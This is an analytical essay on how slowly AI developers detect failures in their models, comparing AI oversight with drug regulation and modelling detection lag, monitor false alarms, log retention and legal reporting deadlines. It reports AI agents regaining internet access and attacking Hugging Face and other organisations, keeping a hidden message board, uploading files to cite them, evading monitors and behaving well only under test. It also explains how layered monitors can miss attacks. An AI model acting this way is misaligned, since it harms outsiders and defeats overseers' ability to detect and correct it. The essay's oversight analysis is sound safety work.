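This weakens the case for delaying releases, since delay would not have prevented these failures. It also weakens the usual case for iterative deployment, because a developer that counts its steps from one public launch to the next leaves out the stage when the model has been tested least. *Beware delaying public deployment* holds up better than either case because of its subtitle.

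OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In August it acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This applies iterative deployment to training, with each run as a step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, already required safeguards during development for models that reach its highest threshold, "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release them.

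### Rules that apply before training

If a model can do damage before its release, governments could regulate it before release too. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by David Janků, argues that they should. Some dangerous abilities appear only after release, when users combine a model with other tools or train it further. A capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Somebody can also steal a model that fails its tests, or release it by mistake. Janků wants policymakers to define which systems are too risky to build at all, and to require safety guarantees before development begins. He also suggests international cooperation to reduce the pressure on companies to cut corners.

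OpenAI gives uncertainty as a reason to learn from deployment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that is very pessimistic about advanced AI, disagrees. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, uncertainty is a reason to wait until somebody knows how to build it safely.

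Janků and OpenAI both observe that tests before release miss some problems. OpenAI concludes that it has to watch models in use, and Janků concludes that governments have to step in before the models exist. They disagree mainly about whether people could recover from the worst failure the tests miss. The developer can learn from a failure if people can recover from it, but otherwise the lesson comes too late to help anyone, however quickly the developer detects the failure.

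The difficulty for Janků is what a guarantee would consist of. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares AI with nuclear power, where the American regulator's risk assessments concentrate on one kind of accident, damage to the reactor core. The dangers of AI are much broader and vaguer, and some questions about them may have no solid answers until the systems that pose the danger exist. Karnofsky thinks it could easily take decades to develop mature risk management. He recommends that companies publish rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, so that the safeguards go through the same fast cycle as the products. (He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

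Karnofsky's objection counts against demanding complete proof of safety, but a rule can be much narrower. In November OpenAI wrote that the responsible approach, for now, is to train frontier models without live internet access. A government could require this of every developer without settling how to align a superintelligence. Somebody would have to check compliance, though, because a developer can be wrong about what its models can access. Anthropic believed its models had no internet access when the models broke into three organisations.

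Transformer reports that California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but neither sets a minimum standard for managing those risks.

### How do medicines cope with long delays?

Defenders of iterative deployment can point out that people already accept long delays in detecting the side effects of drugs. Most trials that lead to US drug approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. By the same arithmetic as in the AI tests above, such a trial will usually miss a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000. It also ends too early to detect one that takes two years to develop.

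In a 2017 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Downing, Ross and colleagues followed all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, and looked for serious safety actions after approval. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports 123 such actions over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, affecting 32 per cent of the medicines. The FDA added 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind, and issued 59 safety communications, and three medicines left the market. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

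Besides detection lag, the 4.2-year figure includes the time it took for enough patients to use the medicine and the time the FDA needed to decide after recognising a problem. It is still long by AI standards, since it would hold about 23 of the 66.5-day intervals between OpenAI's releases in the GPT-5.5 example.

When patients have few alternatives, regulators accept more uncertainty. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved by a faster route between 2011 and 2020 had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This is more than twice the share in the 2017 paper, but most of these drugs got a new entry under "warnings and precautions", a milder step that Downing and colleagues did not count. However, *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites other studies that link faster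 approval with more safety problems later.

Medicine can tolerate a delay of four years partly because the product stays the same. A boxed warning added in the fifth year still protects people who would otherwise take the medicine carelessly in the sixth. A developer that learns about a fault in an AI model after four years will have replaced the model many times, so the lesson is useful only if it applies to the newer models. Medicines also mostly harm the people who take them, who expect some benefit in return, whereas AI agents can harm outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Finally, medicines don't help to design their successors, but agents' undetected misbehaviour in May and June became part of the training of a later model.

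AI also lacks two regulatory safeguards that medicine has, although the US government did restrict the release of GPT-5.6 for a time. A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it, which traditionally takes at least two good trials, and the FDA can order further studies after approval. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new medicines approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one such requirement.

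The closest thing OpenAI has to an outside inspector is the group of four assessors it admitted in November, who work there by agreement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

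Disclosure is also voluntary in most cases. When OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment in September, it said the industry had no common standard. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists some of the cases OpenAI released that day. In one, a model that couldn't find a source for an answer uploaded a file to a public hosting service so that it could cite the file. This happened in October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI released the case.

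AI developers have some advantages over drug companies. They can give a model to a few employees first, much as early drug trials use few volunteers, and then record nearly everything it does, whereas doctors have no comparable record of what a medicine does inside a patient. Developers can also withdraw a model from every customer at once, while a new warning on a medicine helps only if doctors read it. These advantages could make up for some of the missing regulation if developers keep the records, read them, and act on what they find.

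### When is a long lag tolerable?

A developer that can't find failures quickly can still arrange its releases so that late discovery does limited damage. Five conditions matter most.

| Condition | How it helps when detection is slow | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limited exposure | The failure has little to damage | OpenAI's test agents could reach other companies' servers |
| Reversible harm | The developer can put things right afterwards | Other people used the method the model had posted on GitHub |
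| Complete logs | The developer can find out when the failure began and whom it affected | OpenAI's July repairs wiped the agents' message board |
| A working rollback | The failure ends soon after somebody recognises it | Any model whose weights are public |
| Intervals longer than the lag | The next system comes after the lesson | GPT-5.6 and Astra, if a fault in GPT-5.5 had taken 117 days to find |

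A small trial reduces the harm from a failure when detection comes on a fixed date, such as an audit in March, or when the repair takes a fixed number of days. The failure has far fewer chances to occur in that time. A hundred employees who use a model for 117 days add up to 11,700 days of use, and a product with ten million daily users passes that in under two minutes. But a small trial may not help when detection depends on how many times the failure occurs. If people recognise a failure only one time in twenty, it will occur twenty times on average before anyone recognises it, and having fewer users only spreads those occurrences over a longer time. A small trial would still reduce the harm in that case if employees watch more closely than customers would.

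The number of users is also the wrong measure for an agent, since hardly anyone was using the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The developer has to limit what the system can reach, including anything it could reach by breaking out.

Logs make up for slow detection only if they survive unaltered until the problem is detected. In September, OpenAI recommended that developers keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage, where records can't be changed, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

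To roll back a model, a developer needs a way to stop it and a safe earlier version to return to. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI's new "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is quick enough for most purposes, but someone still has to give the order. If the fault has existed for months, the previous version may have it too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that a model with public weights cannot be rolled back at all.

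Meeting the other conditions can't make up for irreversible harm. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, the developer would have to rule out that failure before giving the system a chance to cause it.

The last condition is the hardest for the leading developers to meet, since none of them wants to wait 117 days between models while its competitors don't. But they only need to wait that long between increases in what a system can damage, and they can release a new model without giving it new permissions. On day 30, the supplier of the water company's billing agent could have shipped a better version that still wasn't allowed to issue refunds or change tariffs. It could have added those powers after the quarterly accounts came in, and by then the head of billing would have found the double fees.

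## How far would faster detection change the case?

The billing agent's supplier could have added those powers weeks earlier if someone had found the double fees sooner. Rerunning the delay model with shorter lags shows how much a developer would gain from faster detection, and at what point shortening the lag further would stop helping.

### The model with shorter lags

With exponential lags and a median of 117 days, a developer that releases a new model after 56 days knows of about 15 per cent of the failures that began in the meantime. If it gets the median down to 14 days, the result is

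share found = 1 − (14 / (56 × ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−56/14)) ≈ 1 − 0.361 × 0.938 ≈ 0.66

The table shows two more results from the model. As before, one failure begins every four days, and the developer initially puts a 50% chance on its new model having a serious fault.

| Median lag | Share of the interval's failures found after 56 days | Failures hidden at any moment | Probability of a serious fault after 56 quiet days |
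|---|---|---|---|
| 117 days | 15% | 42 | 42% |
| 30 days | 44% | 11 | 22% |
| 14 days | 66% | 5 | 6% |
| 3 days | 92% | 1 | Close to 0 |

With a median of 14 days, eight quiet weeks are good evidence, and the developer has a real reason to go ahead.

A developer could reach a median lag of 14 days without monitoring its agents in real time. If it searched all their logs every 28 days and recognised every failure in them, it would find half of the failures less than 14 days after they happened, though recognising the failures would be harder than searching that often.

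Once detection takes only two weeks, repair time matters just as much. If every failure took 14 days to find and 14 to fix, and releases were 66.5 days apart, 42 per cent of failures would still be unfixed when the next release came out. Instant detection would reduce that only to 21 per cent.

A developer that only speeds up its existing alarms could also report a much shorter median lag while nearly as many failures remain hidden. Suppose half of all failures have a median lag of 5 days and the other half a median of 485 days, which are the lower and upper quartiles in the public incident data. About 88 failures are then hidden at any moment. If the developer finds the quick half five times faster, the overall median falls from 24 days to 7, but the number of hidden failures stays at about 88. If it finds the slow half five times faster instead, the number drops to 18.

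### A ceiling on what monitors can find

So far the model has assumed that somebody finds every failure eventually. Let *q* be the fraction of failures that no available signal would show, which Bajaj calls structural blindness. If *m* is the median lag for the rest and *T* is the interval between releases, then

share found = (1 − *q*) × [1 − (*m* / (*T* × ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*m*))]

The part in square brackets approaches 1 as *m* shrinks but never exceeds it, so the share found can't exceed 1 − *q*, however fast the monitors are. If *q* is 0.3, the developer finds 46 per cent of the interval's failures with a median of 14 days, 65 per cent with a median of 3 days, and 70 per cent if it detects every detectable failure immediately.

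The ceiling also limits what a quiet period can show. Suppose again that the developer starts with even odds of a serious fault, and that the fault has a 30 per cent chance of being undetectable. Even with instant detection of everything else, the probability of a fault after a quiet period is

0.3 / (0.3 + 1) ≈ 23 per cent

and it stays there after a year of silence. Meanwhile the undetectable failures accumulate. At one failure every four days, 27 of them would begin each year, and they would remain until the developer happened to replace whatever caused them.

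Nobody knows *q* for AI agents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. This suggests that a developer relying on its monitors alone would miss many incidents, but it isn't an estimate of *q*, because people did find those incidents and the monitors might have caught some of them later. Sidhu and colleagues add that companies may be unable to see harm that is spread thinly across many people, and then depend on those people to report it.

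Whether a developer should work on detecting problems faster or on raising the ceiling on the share found depends on how fast detection already is. With *q* at 0.3 and a median of 14 days, the two are about equally useful: halving the median raises the share found from 46 to 57 per cent, and halving *q* raises it to 56. With a median of 3 days, halving the median adds less than 3 percentage points, while halving *q* adds 14. A developer that already detects problems quickly should therefore spend more of its effort on new kinds of evidence, such as careful human judgements of finished work.

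### Which part of the delay does each remedy shorten?

Developers and governments have proposed several remedies, and they act on different parts of the delay.

| Remedy | What it mainly shortens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of trajectories and chains of thought | The time until the first signal | False alarms, and problems that the text doesn't reveal |
| Keeping logs and searching them later | The time to recognise failures that raised no alert, and to find their cause | A failure can wait until the next search |
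| Clear authority to stop a run | The time from the first signal to recognition and correction | Somebody has to see the signal |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Recognition and disclosure | Few people, with access on the company's terms |
| Legal duties to report | The disclosure lag | The clock usually starts at recognition |

Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers monitor in layers. Fast filters screen a model's inputs and outputs as they occur, slower classifiers examine what the filters flag, and periodic reviews of the logs look for failures that the fast filters can't recognise. A provider can therefore detect some failures within seconds and others only after weeks.

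OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack says that the company's current monitors, which read agents' chains of thought, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The agents had regained internet access about three days before the breach, so the lag could have been as long as two days, which would still have left enough time to stop them. But OpenAI improved these monitors after studying the attack, an advantage they won't have with the next kind of failure. Some models have also weakened or evaded monitoring, so a lag measured on one model may not hold for its successor.

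A better check is to test the monitors before anything goes wrong. OpenAI says it is adding tripwires and automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. Like planted flaws, these probes could be used to measure how long detection takes, if the company records when its staff respond to each one.

With a median lag of 117 days, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days would recognise only 16 per cent of failures while it still had the record of how they began. Keeping logs for a year would raise that to 88 per cent. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission wants providers to keep records continuously because the evidence is often scattered and easily overwritten before a provider knows it has a problem. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep incident reports for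 at least five years and detailed records of their safety work for at least ten, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Giving people the authority to stop a run can shorten the detection lag itself, as it might have done for the clerk at the water company. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause work, isolate a system or approve its return, and to build tools that can halt every test of a given type at once. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if paged staff don't respond, which would matter most at night.

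Outside evaluators might recognise a failure that employees now see as normal. They might have found the agents' message board stranger than OpenAI's staff did. But no published evidence shows how much sooner embedded evaluators would find a failure, since the arrangements at OpenAI began only in November.

### How many false alarms can people review?

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 runs a day and one run in 10,000 contains a serious failure, which makes ten failures a day. The company's monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the 99,990 harmless runs. That still produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, so nine of the roughly 1,009 daily alerts are real.

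If *p* is the share of runs that contain a failure, *s* is the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of harmless runs that it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For half of the alerts to be real in this example, the monitor could flag only about one harmless run in 11,000.

A reviewer who needs 15 minutes for each alert and can concentrate on them for six hours a day can review 24. The company therefore needs 42 reviewers at work every day, including weekends. If it has only 20, the backlog grows by 529 alerts a day. After 30 days the backlog is nearly 16,000 and a new alert waits 33 days for review, so the detection lag has grown to about a month even though the monitor still flags failures within minutes.

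The reviewers could instead pick 480 alerts at random each day and discard the rest. They would then recognise about four of the ten failures on the day they happened and miss the other six. A shortage of reviewers therefore either lengthens the lag or has the same effect as a higher *q*.

Adding a second monitor would help. Suppose it examines the 1,009 alerts more slowly and passes on 95 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. People then receive about 59 alerts a day, of which between eight and nine are real, and three reviewers can handle them. However, the company misses slightly more failures. The calculation also assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes. If an agent's reasoning leads both monitors to classify a real attack as a simulated one, the second will discard the alert about it.

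False alarms also limit how readily a company can stop its agents. If the company in the example applied OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts to all 1,009 of its own alerts, and each investigation took the full half hour, its staff would have 21 urgent investigations open at any moment. OpenAI keeps the rule workable by applying it only to its most severe alerts, but the rule then depends on rating alerts correctly, which OpenAI's monitoring did not always do in September.

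Sidhu and colleagues expect balancing sensitivity against the burden of alerts to become harder as AI systems grow. That seems likely if the number of runs grows faster than the number of reviewers. If a company's agents became ten times safer, it would still get almost as many false alarms, and an even smaller share of its alerts would be real. After months of false alarms, reviewers may reasonably expect the next alert to be false too.

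### When do the legal clocks start?

A duty to report puts a limit on the disclosure lag. How useful the limit is depends on when the clock starts.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, as worded in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text. New York's RAISE Act is stricter and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text published by the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to form a reasonable belief that one has.

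According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The code of practice sets similar deadlines for its signatories, and BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice key takeaways* also lists the code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the two-day period for infrastructure starts when the developer becomes aware of the disruption, and that the developer needs only a reasonable suspicion that its model was the cause.

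| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, for signatories | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The developer becomes aware of the incident |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident or the imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risk | The developer determines that an incident has occurred or has grounds to believe so; for the 24-hour deadline, it discovers the risk |

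If a failure goes unseen for 117 days, California's deadline allows the authorities to hear of it up to 132 days after it began, and New York's allows up to 120 days. New York's stricter law shortens the delay by 12 days, but nearly all of it remains. Even the shortest deadlines may be too long for an emergency. Shaffer Shane and colleagues criticise the EU's deadlines of 2 to 15 days because responders may need information within hours or minutes.

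A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also gives a developer a slight reason not to look for incidents, since the deadline doesn't start until it finds one. New York's wording weakens that incentive, because a developer that already has the relevant facts can't postpone the deadline by declining to conclude that an incident occurred. The EU's code requires signatories to look for incidents. They must monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also update the authorities every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. Of these rules, only the code's requirement to look for incidents could shorten the detection lag directly.

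California and New York use the same four narrow definitions of a critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so the developer would have had to report it only if it met the fourth definition, and lawyers could argue about whether it did. The agents' notes in May would almost certainly not have met any of the four.

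This leaves a gap for anyone who relies on warning shots. Sidhu and colleagues observe that established high-risk industries systematically collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. California and New York will also exempt the reports they do receive from public records requests. Each state will publish an anonymised summary once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Officials may therefore get a prompt warning, but the public could wait a year for the summary.

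### Finding failures sooner or releasing later

A developer can also give itself more time by waiting longer between releases. In the model, the share of an interval's failures that the developer has found depends only on *T*/*m*, the ratio of the interval to the median lag. With a 56-day interval, cutting the median lag from 117 days to 14 raises the share from 15 to 66 per cent. Keeping the lag at 117 days and lengthening the interval to 468 days has the same effect. Combining a median lag of 28 days with an interval of 112 would also give 66 per cent.

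The two approaches affect users of the current model differently. With the short lag and the short interval, 14 failures begin before the next release, and about five are still hidden when it comes. With the long lag and the long interval, 117 failures begin and about 40 are still hidden. Waiting gives the developer a better basis for its next decision, but it does not end the present failures any sooner.

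Unlike faster monitoring, waiting leaves more time for repairs and for outsiders to respond. It can also reveal some failures below the ceiling, because harm that no monitor detects may eventually affect someone's finances or health. But a developer gets these benefits only if it slows development as well as release. If capability doubles every 120 days and work continues as usual, the model released after 468 days will be about 15 times as capable as the last one.

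Faster detection is enough for failures like the double fees, where the harm builds up slowly, the company can repay it, and the repair takes days. If the clerk had been able to recognise the failure on day 9 and the repair had still taken five days, the fees would have stopped on day 14 instead of day 52. The company could have refunded everyone long before its supplier had a new version ready. Most ordinary software faults and some of the agents' honest mistakes are probably of this kind, provided somebody tests the work early.

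For other failures, faster detection is not enough unless releases also slow down. Suppose a fault lies in the model's training, as it partly did in July, and retraining and testing a replacement take 90 days. Cutting the detection lag from 117 days to 3 reduces the average number of releases before the fix from 3.1 to 1.4. Instant detection would still leave 1.35, because the repair alone takes longer than the 66.5 days between releases. The developer then has to hold back the next model or release it with a known fault. The same applies when a government has to respond, since few can act within 66.5 days.

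Detection after the event is too late when the harm is immediate or irreversible, as it was for the 15 systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's package before PyPI removed it. A developer can prevent such harm only by limiting what an agent can reach or by checking its actions before they take effect. If the agent works for a long time, these checks must very rarely block harmless actions. A monitor that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless actions, with independent errors, will interrupt 99 per cent of harmless runs that are 500 actions long. To interrupt fewer than 5 per cent of them, it could block only about one harmless action in 10,000.

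Some sudden harms begin slowly, however. The agents' first notes appeared 60 days before the attack on Hugging Face, so a developer that quickly found and understood early signs could have prevented irreversible harm. Faster detection would probably help most in such cases, although early signs are harder to tell from false alarms.

Finally, detection can't begin until the harm appears. More time helps if the harm develops by itself, as the effects of leaded petrol on the public did, and people keep looking for it, but not if the harm depends on an opportunity that the model hasn't had. A model that would misuse control of a company's bank account will show no such misuse until someone gives it the account, whether that takes 56 days or 468. To detect the problem before then, the developer would have to give the model a test account that appears real to it.
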